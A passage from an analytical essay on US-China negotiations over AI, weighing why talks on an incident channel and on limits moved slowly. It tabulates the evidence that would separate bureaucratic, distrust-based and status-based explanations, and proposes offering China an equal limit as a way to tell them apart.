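Once Bessent and He met in person, the incident channel took less than a week. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on it in the talks before the summit. The approaching summit must also have helped, since both leaders wanted something to announce. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process", which fairly describes the situation after the September summit.

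This explanation is only probable, because a slow bureaucracy can also hide deliberate stalling, as in Dong's model. It also doesn't explain the absence of limits, which Trump openly opposed. On the evidence so far, disorganisation and quarrels over copying account for much of the delay in starting talks, and Trump's opposition was enough to keep limits out of them. How China would have responded to a proposal for limits remains untested.

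### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wants better terms | Washington names a lead or a price at which it would accept limits | It had named neither in public |
| The follower refuses second place | China rejects a limit that keeps it behind but accepts an equal one | Washington had offered neither |
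| Distrust | Both accept a limit in principle but cannot agree on inspection | They had announced no such limit |
| Bureaucracy | Talks speed up once each side gives one official authority over them | The channel followed quickly after Bessent met He |

The United States would learn most about the main obstacle on China's side by offering an equal limit. If China accepted it with inspections, neither distrust nor a general dislike of limits could have been the main obstacle. If it accepted the limit but refused inspections, distrust or secrecy would be the more likely cause. If it asked for time to catch up first, that would support the view that it is refusing a limit that would keep it in second place. Another vague proposal for guardrails would reveal less, because China could welcome it whichever explanation was correct. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit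 in Miami.
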